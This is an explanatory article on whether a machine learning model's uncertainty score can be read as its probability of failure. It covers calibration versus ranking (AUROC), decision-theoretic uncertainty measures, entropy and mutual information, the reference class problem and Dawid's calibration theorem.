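# Can a Model's Predicted Uncertainty Be Read as Its Probability of Failure?

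## What does it mean to read uncertainty as a chance of failure?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust a model's individual predictions. It usually gives each prediction an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is less trustworthy. Engineers use these scores to decide when a system can act on a prediction and when it should hand the case to a person or a back-up sensor.

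Suppose an image classifier labels a photo "cat" with an uncertainty score of 0.1, and the operator takes this as a 10% chance that the label is wrong. Vendors encourage that reading. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* say that the image-recognition service's confidence score, which runs from 0 to 100, indicates "the probability that a given prediction is correct". IBM's *Confidence score*, a documentation page for inspection software, explains a value of 0.75 as 75% confidence that the software has identified an object correctly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), teaches students to interpret a classifier's output probabilities the same way.

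Other researchers are more cautious. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, say the most common requirement for a confidence estimate is that it match the actual probability of being right, which leaves open whether a particular estimate does. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, say people often mistake a classifier's output probabilities for its confidence.

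### Choosing the failure event

Reading uncertainty as a chance of failure requires stating what counts as the model being wrong. That condition is the failure event, and the model whose predictions may fail is the base model. The failure probability is the probability of the failure event, given stated information about the case.

For a photo classifier, the obvious choice of failure is a wrong label, but we still have to decide what makes a label wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues show a photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that is labelled only "desk" although it contains several other objects that ImageNet has labels for. A classifier that names one of those objects fails if failure means disagreeing with the official label, but not if it means naming something that isn't in the photo.

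For a numerical prediction, the probability of failure depends on how much error is tolerated. A model that estimates the distance to the car ahead will almost never be exactly right, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. The same estimate has a lower probability of failure if the tolerance is two metres than if it is half a metre.

Sometimes only errors in one direction matter. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) studies a controller that keeps a safe gap between two vehicles driving in convoy. A model estimates the road friction under the leading vehicle. If the estimate is too low, the controller underestimates how hard the leader can brake and leaves too short a gap. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap longer than necessary. The uncertainty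 score therefore covers only estimates that are too low.

Groß and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from failure probability. They define certainty as a lower bound on the probability of being correct, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, and uncertainty as one minus that bound. An uncertainty of 100% means nobody knows whether the failure is present, whereas a failure probability of 100% means it definitely is. Under this definition, the operator's 0.1 would mean a failure probability of at most 10%, and a high score might reflect limited evidence rather than a bad prediction.

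The failure event can also cover a whole task. *You Only Think Once* (2026) concerns a model that answers questions about images, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The reasoning succeeds if it finishes with a correct answer, so wrong answers and reasoning that never finishes both count as failures.

### Where the number comes from

Most classifiers give a probability to every possible label, and together these probabilities are the model's predictive distribution for that input. For the photo in the opening case, they might be 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox. The probability of the chosen answer, here 0.90, is the top-class confidence. Subtracting it from one gives the operator's 0.1.

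These numbers look like probabilities because the network's last step, the softmax function, exponentiates the raw score for each label and divides each result by their total. Any set of raw scores therefore becomes a set of positive numbers that sum to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave a top-class confidence of 91% when fed random noise.

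Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome that more training data would not remove. The "desk" photo is an example, because its official label would still be a matter of chance no matter how many photos the model had seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learned mostly from daylight video and now drives at night.

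Both sources of uncertainty produce errors, so a failure probability has to reflect both. A model that has learned all there is to know about a photo with two equally likely labels has no epistemic uncertainty left, but it will still be wrong half the time. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the division between the two sources a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, giving the model a second view of the scene may resolve an ambiguity that no number of single photos would.

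A single network's top-class confidence is the cheapest source of an uncertainty score. Three other approaches are in wide use.

MC dropout runs one network many times on the same input, each time with a random set of units switched off. Gal and Ghahramani average the outputs to get the prediction and use the spread of those outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training five networks on the full dataset from different random starting settings and averaging their probabilities. The members' disagreement on an input can also serve as an uncertainty score for that input.

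A failure head is a small model that learns to predict whether the base model is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) attached one to the next-to-last layer of a trained image classifier without changing the classifier's predictions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a related method that uses a reasoning model's internal states to predict whether its final answer will be right.

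The same method can produce uncertainty numbers with different meanings. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that reduces the set to one number. An ensemble's 0.1 could be one minus the averaged top-class confidence, but it could also be a variance or an entropy, which measure how widely predictions or probabilities are spread rather than how often the chosen answer is wrong.

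The method used to estimate uncertainty can even change which predictions fail. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns that predicted labels based on averaged MC dropout outputs most likely produce different errors from the original network's. A test meant to compare two uncertainty scores may then be comparing two base models.

### Ranking and calibration

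An uncertainty score can rank failures above successes, whatever its numerical values, which lets the operator find errors quickly by checking the highest-scored photos. A score can also be calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies, so that photos scored 0.1 turn out to be wrong 10% of the time.

In 2018 an outside expert complained to BuzzFeed News that Amazon's documentation for its face recognition tools explained only that higher scores were better. That is a claim about ranking, and it needs different evidence from the line about probability in AWS's FAQ, which is about calibration.

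Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photos, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. It mislabels 40 of the easy photos (5%) and 60 of the hard ones (30%), for 100 errors in all.

Suppose every photo gets a score of 0.10. The score is calibrated, since 10% of the photos are wrong, but it doesn't help the operator choose which photos to check. Now suppose easy photos get 0.01 and hard photos 0.02. An operator who checks the 200 highest-scored photos, which are the hard ones, finds 60 of the 100 errors, while a random 200 would contain about 20. But these scores are far too low as probabilities. They imply 8 errors among the easy photos and 4 among the hard ones, when there are actually 40 and 60. Scores of 0.05 for easy photos and 0.30 for hard ones would keep the same order and match the actual error rates.

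The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts a tie as one half, as is usual. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the score carries no information about correctness.

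The example has 100 failures and 900 successes, which make 90,000 pairs of one failure and one success. With the constant score, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. With either of the two-value scores, the failure scores higher in the 60 × 760 = 45,600 pairs of a hard failure and an easy success. Another 38,800 pairs are ties because both photos come from the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000, or about 0.72.

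| Score on easy photos | Score on hard photos | Errors implied | Errors made | AUROC | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 12 | 100 | 0.72 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 100 | 100 | 0.72 | yes |

The AUROC is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) shows this with 10,000 simulated predictions and two imaginary models whose confidence scores differ by a fixed amount. The models have the same AUROC but different calibration errors.

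Calibration needs a different test. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for confidence: among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p must be correct. Restated for an uncertainty score u, the condition is

P(failure | score = u) = u, for every value u that the score takes.

A reliability diagram shows how close a model comes to calibration. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by score, then plots the observed failure rate in each bin against the bin's average score. (Guo and colleagues plot accuracy against confidence, which gives the same diagram with both axes reversed.) A calibrated score puts every point on the diagonal. The constant score in the example gives a single point, at 0.10 on both axes. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 give points at failure rates of 0.05 and 0.30, well above the diagonal. Changing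 those scores to 0.05 and 0.30 moves both points onto it.

Expected calibration error, a common summary figure, weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the cases, which the diagram does not show. For the scores 0.01 and 0.02, it is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.088.

Accuracy and AUROC do not measure calibration, though they are easily mistaken for evidence of it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. It mislabelled about 5% of them, and its confidence in the top class separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93. But its average confidence on the wrong answers was 80%, which they present as a sign that confidence is misleading when taken at face value.

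That figure alone does not show miscalibration. In the 1,000-photo example, the calibrated scores of 0.05 and 0.30 correspond to confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, so the average confidence over the 40 easy errors and 60 hard ones is 80%. A calibrated model makes some mistakes with high confidence, because one in twenty of its 95% predictions should be wrong. Detecting miscalibration requires looking at all the predictions made at a given confidence, right and wrong together.

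Guo and colleagues did this for two networks on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. The average confidence of a small, older 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer architectures, including vision transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. The match between top-class confidence and the frequency of correct answers therefore has to be measured for each model.

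The operator can read an uncertainty score of 0.1 as a 10% chance of error if three conditions hold. First, the score must have the form of a probability, a number between 0 and 1 assigned to an event. Second, that event must be the failure the operator is concerned with. If the concern is that a friction estimate is too low, a sound 10% chance that it is off in either direction is the wrong probability. Third, the score must match how often that failure occurs among relevant cases in the setting where the operator uses it, though which cases are relevant is open to dispute.

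The constant score of 0.10 meets the last condition on the 1,000 photos above. If the same classifier is then given 500 easy and 500 hard photos, and its error rate on each group stays the same, it will make 175 errors. The constant score is now too low, because the overall error rate is 17.5%, but scores of 0.05 for easy photos and 0.30 for hard ones still match the error rates.

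## Which uncertainty measures are error probabilities by definition?

An uncertainty score can be checked against the failure rate only if it is a probability of the failure event, and many scores are not. For the cat photo, with its probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, one minus the top-class confidence is 0.10, the Gini impurity (another common measure) is 0.18, and the entropy is 0.56 bits. An operator who read each of these as the chance of error would get three different answers from the same predictive distribution.

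### Uncertainty as expected loss

Decision theory offers a way to tell these measures apart. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) argued that the right measure of uncertainty depends on how the knowledge will be used. If someone has to choose an action, and a loss function specifies how bad each action is under each outcome, that loss function should determine the measure.

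Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the general formula. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x, and let L(x, a) be the loss from action a when x happens. Each action has an expected loss, and the uncertainty of p is the expected loss of the best action:

U(p) = min over a of Σ p(x) L(x, a), summing over the outcomes x.

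Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply this to machine learning, with the model's predictive distribution as p. They conclude that the loss function determines which uncertainty measure to use, so the choice doesn't have to be arbitrary. Two people with different loss functions should therefore use different measures for the same prediction.

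Suppose first that the action is to report a number a, and the loss is the squared error (a − x)². The expected loss equals the variance of p plus the squared distance between a and the mean of p. Reporting the mean removes the second term, so the uncertainty is the variance.

Entropy comes from a different task, in which the action is to report a probability q(x) for every outcome x. The log loss, −log q(x), is large when q gave the actual outcome a low probability. Its expected value under p is −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is smallest when q equals p. That minimum is −Σ p(x) log p(x), the Shannon entropy, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

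A classifier usually has the simpler task of naming one label. The zero-one loss is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Naming label a therefore has an expected loss of 1 − p(a), so the best choice is the most probable label. The uncertainty is 1 − p_max, where p_max is the top-class confidence.

Of these three measures, only 1 − p_max is an error probability, because it is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when a failure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected value of any such quantity is the probability of that failure. Squared loss weights large errors more heavily than small ones, so its expected value is not a probability. Log loss is computed from the whole set of predicted probabilities, regardless of which label the classifier chooses. Entropy can also exceed 1, reaching almost 10 bits for a thousand equally likely labels. Its value changes with the base of the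 logarithm, so the cat photo's 0.56 bits is 0.39 in natural units.

The Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p(x)², follows from the Brier loss, a squared error on the reported probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) notes that the impurity is the probability of error for someone who picks a label at random according to the true probabilities. So it is an error probability, but for a procedure that classifiers don't normally use. For the cat photo, random picking has an 18% chance of error, compared with 10% for always saying "cat".

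The formula 1 − p_max also assumes that the system outputs its most probable label. A screening tool might instead report "tumour" whenever the probability of one exceeds 0.2, because missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. If the model gives a scan a 0.25 probability of tumour, the tool reports "tumour", which has a 0.75 probability of being wrong according to the model, but 1 − p_max is only 0.25. The correct formula for any output label a is 1 − p(a).

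### The model's belief and the actual error rate

Even the right formula uses the model's own probabilities, which decision theorists call its beliefs. The cat photo's 0.10 is an error probability by definition, but only under those probabilities. The model is calibrated if error probabilities like this one match the actual error rates.

Bickford Smith and colleagues identify two conditions under which a model's uncertainty is a sensible estimate of the loss it will incur. The model must directly target the distribution that will generate the test cases, and the penalty for a bad estimate must grow with the square of its error. The uncertainty is then the best estimate of the loss given the model's beliefs, but it can still be inaccurate because those beliefs can be wrong. They therefore advise developers to treat uncertainty and performance as separate quantities and to check the model against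 outside data.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) evaluate the true probabilities on outcomes drawn from the model and split the expected loss into three terms. Two of them, the disagreement among the model's possible versions and the average entropy of those versions, need no labels. The third measures the gap between the model and reality, and generally can't be calculated without knowing the true distribution.

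### What entropy implies about error

No formula can convert an entropy of one bit into a single error probability, because predictions with the same entropy can have different expected errors. Over three labels, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135) both have an entropy of one bit, but the expected error, 1 − p_max, is 0.5 for the first and 0.227 for the second.

Entropy does limit what the expected error can be. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, collect the known bounds. Let ε be the expected error, H the entropy in bits and M the number of labels. One bound, which they credit to Hellman and Raviv among others, sets a maximum:

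ε ≤ H / 2.

Fano's inequality sets a minimum, though it does so indirectly:

H ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1).

Here h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability ε. The inequality follows from splitting the uncertainty into two parts. Uncertainty about whether the top label is right accounts for h(ε) bits. If the top label is wrong, which has probability ε, it is also uncertain which of the other M − 1 labels is correct. In that case, this adds at most log₂(M − 1) bits, and exactly that many when those labels are equally likely.

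Of the two predictions above, (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches the Hellman-Raviv maximum of 0.5. The other, (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135), reaches Fano's minimum of 0.227 because it divides its remaining probability evenly between the other two labels. A three-label prediction with one bit of entropy can have any expected error between these two values. With a thousand labels, the minimum falls to about 0.065.

Entropy can also rank predictions in a different order from their expected error. The prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has 1.37 bits of entropy and an expected error of 0.4. An operator who checks high-entropy photos first would check it before (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has less entropy but a higher expected error. This can't happen with two labels, because the entropy is then h(ε), which rises with the expected error ε until ε reaches 0.5, so 0.469 bits always means an expected error of 10%.

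Hofman and colleagues prove that a system that may decline to answer minimises its average loss over all possible rejection rates by rejecting the cases with the highest expected loss first. The expected loss must be calculated with the same loss function that grades the answers. They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on forest cover data. Rejection worked best when the uncertainty measure matched the grading loss, and the advantage was greatest when the grading counted wrong labels. The proof assumes accurate predicted losses, so poor probabilities weaken the advantage.

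### From a standard deviation to a tolerance

Variance poses a similar problem for numerical predictions. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and failure means an error of more than 2 metres. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, 4.6% of them will exceed 2 metres.

Without the Gaussian assumption, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error of at least two standard deviations to 25%. If errors of at least t metres occur with probability p, they contribute at least pt² to the average squared error, which equals the variance σ² when errors are centred on zero. Therefore p is at most σ²/t², which is 1/4 when t is two standard deviations.

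An estimate with a standard deviation of 1 metre can reach the 25% limit or never fail. It reaches the limit if it is exactly right three quarters of the time and off by 2 metres the rest of the time, equally often in each direction, provided an error of exactly 2 metres counts as a failure. It never fails if it is always off by exactly 1 metre, half the time too long and half the time too short.

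Chebyshev's inequality becomes useless at a tighter tolerance. If failure means an error above half a metre, the Gaussian probability is 62%, while Chebyshev's upper bound is 400%. If only errors in one direction matter, as with the road-friction estimates for the convoy, the Gaussian probability of an error beyond two standard deviations in that direction is 2.3%. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, allows up to 20%.

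These calculations also assume that the estimates are right on average. If they average 1 metre too long, and the errors are still Gaussian with the same standard deviation, 16% of the errors will exceed the 2-metre tolerance. The model's standard deviation does not reflect that bias.

A model that provides a full predictive distribution avoids the conversion. If the loss is 1 when the estimate is off by more than the tolerance and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability that the distribution places outside the tolerance band around the estimate. This is a failure probability by definition, just as 1 − p_max is for a classifier, but in both cases the model's distribution may be wrong.

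### Mutual information can miss error entirely

Ensembles and MC dropout produce several predictive distributions for each input, which makes another measure possible. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual members:

mutual information = H(average of the members) − average of H(each member).

Mutual information is zero when all the ensemble members give the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. In the usual interpretation, the entropy of the average is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed using mutual information to choose training data, and named the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

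The following table shows three two-member ensembles that choose between labels A and B. The expected error is one minus the top-class confidence of the averaged prediction.

| Members' probabilities for A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
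| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

When both members assign 50% to each label, they agree, so the mutual information is zero. But the ensemble's predictions imply an expected error of 50%, the highest possible with two labels. When one member assigns 100% to A and the other assigns 100% to B, the expected error is still 50%, but the mutual information is at its maximum. The third ensemble has more mutual information than the first but half its expected error, so a user who read mutual information as the risk of error would wrongly trust the first more.

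Hofman and colleagues show how to divide the expected error itself. One part is the average error that the members expect for their own favourite labels. The other is the additional error from making all of them accept the ensemble's choice. For the three ensembles in the table, the split is 0.5 + 0, 0 + 0.5 and 0.25 + 0. Neither part is the failure probability on its own, even when both come from zero-one loss. Only their sum is. (The rate at which members pick different labels is yet another measure, and it equals the error rate only under special conditions.)

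Different versions of a model can also agree because they lack data. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a paper on identifying aircraft types in images, considers a type with very few training examples that every version scores below competing types by a stable margin. The versions all give the same wrong answer, so the mutual information is near zero where the model has the least data. One minus the top-class confidence is also low if the versions are confident in that answer.

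### Criticism of the entropy decomposition

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that mutual information measures lack of knowledge. They imagine a learner who doesn't know the probability θ of a positive label. The usual way to represent complete ignorance is to treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The total uncertainty is then one bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric, although the learner has no idea how random the outcome is. Mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit when the learner is sure that θ is either 0 or 1 and considers both equally likely, even though this learner knows that the outcome isn't random. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

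They also object that the measure changes when a belief shifts without getting wider. If θ is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.039 bits. Shifting the range to between 0.45 and 0.85 raises it only to 0.043, not to the 0.08 they report. But the expected error falls from 0.50 to 0.35, because the mean of θ rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

Wimmer and colleagues are mistaken in one of their criticisms, that spreading a belief more widely around the same average can fail to increase mutual information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. Spreading the belief leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second, because entropy is a concave function, so mutual information must increase. The example in Wimmer and colleagues'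 paper changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the claim. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who co-authored that paper, later stated the correct result.

Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. A learner with no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale and the parts must sum to the total, the aleatoric part has to be zero, however noisy the outcome is. Wimmer and colleagues argue that total minus epistemic uncertainty can at best be a lower bound on the true noise.

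They found related problems in their experiments. When they trained image classifiers on growing shares of two standard datasets, the aleatoric estimate fell in three out of four cases, although more data should not reduce that kind of uncertainty. In another test, they shrank the images to about three pixels by three. Accuracy collapsed, but with one exception the mutual information stayed low and almost constant, so it failed as an indicator of error. That behavior may be defensible for a measure of reducible uncertainty, since a better-trained model could not recover the lost detail either. Total entropy behaved fairly sensibly throughout.

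Alamri and colleagues question the criticism's method of starting from axioms that every uncertainty measure must satisfy. They argue that uncertainty measures should instead follow from the choice of model and loss. Their argument supports mutual information as the disagreement term that log loss produces, but not as a probability of error, which would require a different loss.

### Why mutual information helps to choose training data

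Mutual information is low when an example's correct label is effectively a coin toss. This makes it a poor guide to error but useful in active learning, where a model selects the examples that people should label next. Labeling such an example would teach the model little, even though its entropy is high. Houlsby and colleagues point to earlier demonstrations in which models that selected by entropy alone kept choosing these noisy examples. Mutual information is high when the members are individually confident but contradict each other, so that a label will show which of them are wrong. It equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters from learning the label.

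In simple simulations, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was a poor estimate of how far the entropy of predictions would fall with unlimited data, but a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. They suggest this is why BALD beat plain entropy in their active-learning experiments, since active learning usually concerns only the next few examples. They do not claim that the pattern holds everywhere. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) also warns that information about parameters may do little to improve the predictions that matter to the user.

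Hofman and colleagues tested measures for choosing which data to label, using MC dropout on handwritten digits, medical images and other data. The epistemic part of zero-one loss, which is positive only when members favour different labels, gave better accuracy for the same number of labels. Mutual information did best at recognising unfamiliar images. With ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 photos from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.78 for the zero-one measure. The researchers caution that the ranking may depend on which unfamiliar images the test includes. This AUROC doesn't measure error detection, because it compares familiar with unfamiliar images rather than right with wrong answers.

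## Can a single prediction have a probability of being wrong?

The failure frequencies in the earlier examples apply to groups of photos, but an operator has to decide about one photo at a time. A fixed network with no random step gives a photo the same label every time. If the photo has a definite correct answer, a label such as "cat" is either right or wrong, and repeated runs will either all succeed or all fail. It is therefore unclear what a 10% chance of error could mean for that photo.

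Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, surveys the answers that statisticians and philosophers have given. Three of them matter here.

On the frequency reading, the 10% means that the classifier mislabels one in ten photos like this one. The figure applies to this photo only because the photo belongs to that group.

On the belief reading, the 10% is how strongly someone who doesn't know the answer should believe that the prediction is wrong. The usual definition uses betting odds: your probability of an error is 10% if you would consider odds of nine to one against it fair. You can hold this degree of belief even though the prediction is already either right or wrong. Similarly, a coin that has landed under a cup already shows heads or tails, but anyone who hasn't looked can reasonably give each a probability of 50%.

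The third reading treats probability as a physical feature of a random process. Karl Popper called it a propensity, and others call it objective chance. On this reading, if a fixed photo has one correct label, the chance that a fixed network mislabels it is 0 or 1. Intermediate chances require real randomness, such as sensor noise in the photo or a network that samples its answers. Safety engineers make a related distinction between random hardware failures and systematic faults. Dawid complains that propensity theorists give little guidance on how to find a propensity's value, except by counting frequencies.

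The belief and frequency readings are closely related. Suppose someone regards a long series of cases as exchangeable, meaning that they consider every order of the same successes and failures equally likely. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this person must believe the failure rate will settle at some value and, on learning that value, must adopt it as the probability of failure in each case. Exchangeability depends on what the person knows, though. Someone who learns that one of the photos shows a night scene, and that night scenes are harder, can no longer treat that photo as interchangeable with the others.

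### The reference class problem

In the earlier example, the classifier mislabels 40 of the 800 easy photos. Suppose 100 of the 800 are night photos, and 20 of the 40 errors are among them. A night photo then has a failure rate of 5% if we count over all easy photos, and 20% if we count over only the easy night photos. The other 700 photos have the remaining 20 errors, a rate of 2.9%.

An uncertainty score of 0.05 matches the model's failure rate across all 800 photos, but the failure rate is four times the score for the night photos and just over half the score for the rest.

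The group over which we count failures is the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because the narrowest class that contains a photo is the photo itself, with a failure rate of 0% or 100%. Even before classes shrink to a single photo, they become too small for us to estimate their failure rates precisely. With 40 errors in 800 photos, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 3.5% to 6.5%. With 20 errors in 100 night photos, it runs from 12% to 28%.

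These intervals describe the failure rate of a class. Dawid criticises three psychologists who tried to calculate an interval for a single deal of a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. They applied the usual formula to a sample of one and got an interval of 12% to 99%. But the make-up of the deck gives the exact probability of winning, and the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%.

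Narrowing the class also gives no answer when two classes overlap. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could use Karl's failure rate in his other exams, or the failure rate of other students in statistics. Neither class contains the other, and the two rates will usually differ. Similarly, a night photo from a new camera belongs to both the class of night photos and the class of photos from that camera.

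Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main readings of probability face versions of the reference class problem, which philosophers often treat as an objection to the frequency reading alone. A propensity depends on how we describe the set-up that has it. A degree of belief depends on which evidence the believer takes into account, and if that evidence includes several frequencies, something has to determine which one should guide the belief. A theory can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that it then doesn't explain why probabilities are a good guide to action. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to a proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients.

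Hájek separates the question of what the photo's probability of failure is from the question of which probability should guide a decision. He answers the first by arguing that probability is fundamentally conditional, so the photo has a probability of failure only given some description of it. That probability is 5% given that the photo is easy and 20% given that it is an easy night photo, and the two figures are consistent. He concedes that this answer leaves the second question open.

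Dawid advises using the most detailed information available, unless the extra detail makes the forecasts too unreliable. He also shows that if detailed and coarse forecasts are both valid, the detailed ones average out to the coarse one. For the easy photos, 100 forecasts of 20% and 700 of 2.9% average to 5%. The same holds if complete information would reveal every outcome in advance, so that the detailed probabilities are all 0 or 1. A score of 0.05 can therefore be sound even for a deterministic network, provided that the person using the score lacks the information that would reveal each outcome.

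### Dawid's calibration theorem

If a probability is a degree of belief, we need a reason to expect it to match a frequency. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proved that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must expect this match.

Each day, the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, and learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. All the forecasts come from one joint probability distribution over everything that might happen, updated on what has happened so far. Statisticians call such a forecaster coherent. A critic then selects days to test, using any rule that relies only on information available when the forecast is made, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "Tuesdays after two wet days".

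Among the selected days up to day k, let p_k be the fraction on which it rained and π_k the average forecast. The theorem says that if the critic goes on selecting days forever, then

p_k − π_k → 0, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

The proof treats the forecasts as a series of fair bets. Each day, the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and the forecast has an expected value of zero, given what the forecaster knows. The critic can't change that by choosing which days to count, so the differences average out to zero in the long run. The same argument applies to a monitoring system that scores each photo for error and receives feedback on whether the label was right before scoring the next one.

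The theorem is much less useful to an outsider, because "probability one" refers to the forecaster's own beliefs. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

Dawid found the result troubling. A coherent forecaster has to give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, although real forecasters often are. If the forecaster's 30% forecasts come true 20% of the time, it is sensible to adjust them, but doing so departs from the original distribution and makes the forecaster incoherent. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as provisionally as they would a statistical system's, and replace them if they fail. Kadane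 disagreed, arguing that the original distribution already specifies how the forecaster would respond to any evidence, so it is reasonable to expect to learn.

No distribution is calibrated whatever happens, as Dawid had suspected and Oakes (1985) proved. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, a critic who selects the low forecasts will find that it rained every time. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, a later paper by the philosopher Gordon Belot, shows that most of the sequences a forecaster could meet, in a topological sense of "most", make the forecasts miscalibrated. Forecasters who choose their numbers partly at random can achieve calibration on any sequence, but only if the outcome can't depend on the result of that day's random choice.

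### Should a Bayesian expect zero calibration error?

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, seems to contradict Dawid. Gopal argues that calibration error is almost always the wrong test for a model that accounts for uncertainty in its parameters, such as an ensemble or a network using MC dropout, and that we should not expect even a good model of this kind to have a calibration error of zero.

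In Gopal's example, every observation comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. The model's distribution for θ is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over θ gives a predictive distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, so the model assigns a 50% probability to an observation below zero. If the true θ is 0.5, only 31% of observations fall below zero. More test data won't close this gap, even though 0.5 is a plausible value under the model's distribution for θ.

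The calculation is right, but it assumes that the model never learns from the test outcomes. If it did learn from them, as in Dawid's theorem, its belief about θ would narrow. After 100 observations, the centre of its predictive distribution would be close to 0.5, and about half of the later observations would fall below that centre.

The two cases differ in whether the forecaster gets feedback, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) had already stated in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the forecaster expects to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if they are also independent. Gopal's observations are exchangeable but not independent, because they share the same unknown θ. Researchers normally test a network on a fixed set of cases without updating it, so Gopal's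 argument applies to standard tests.

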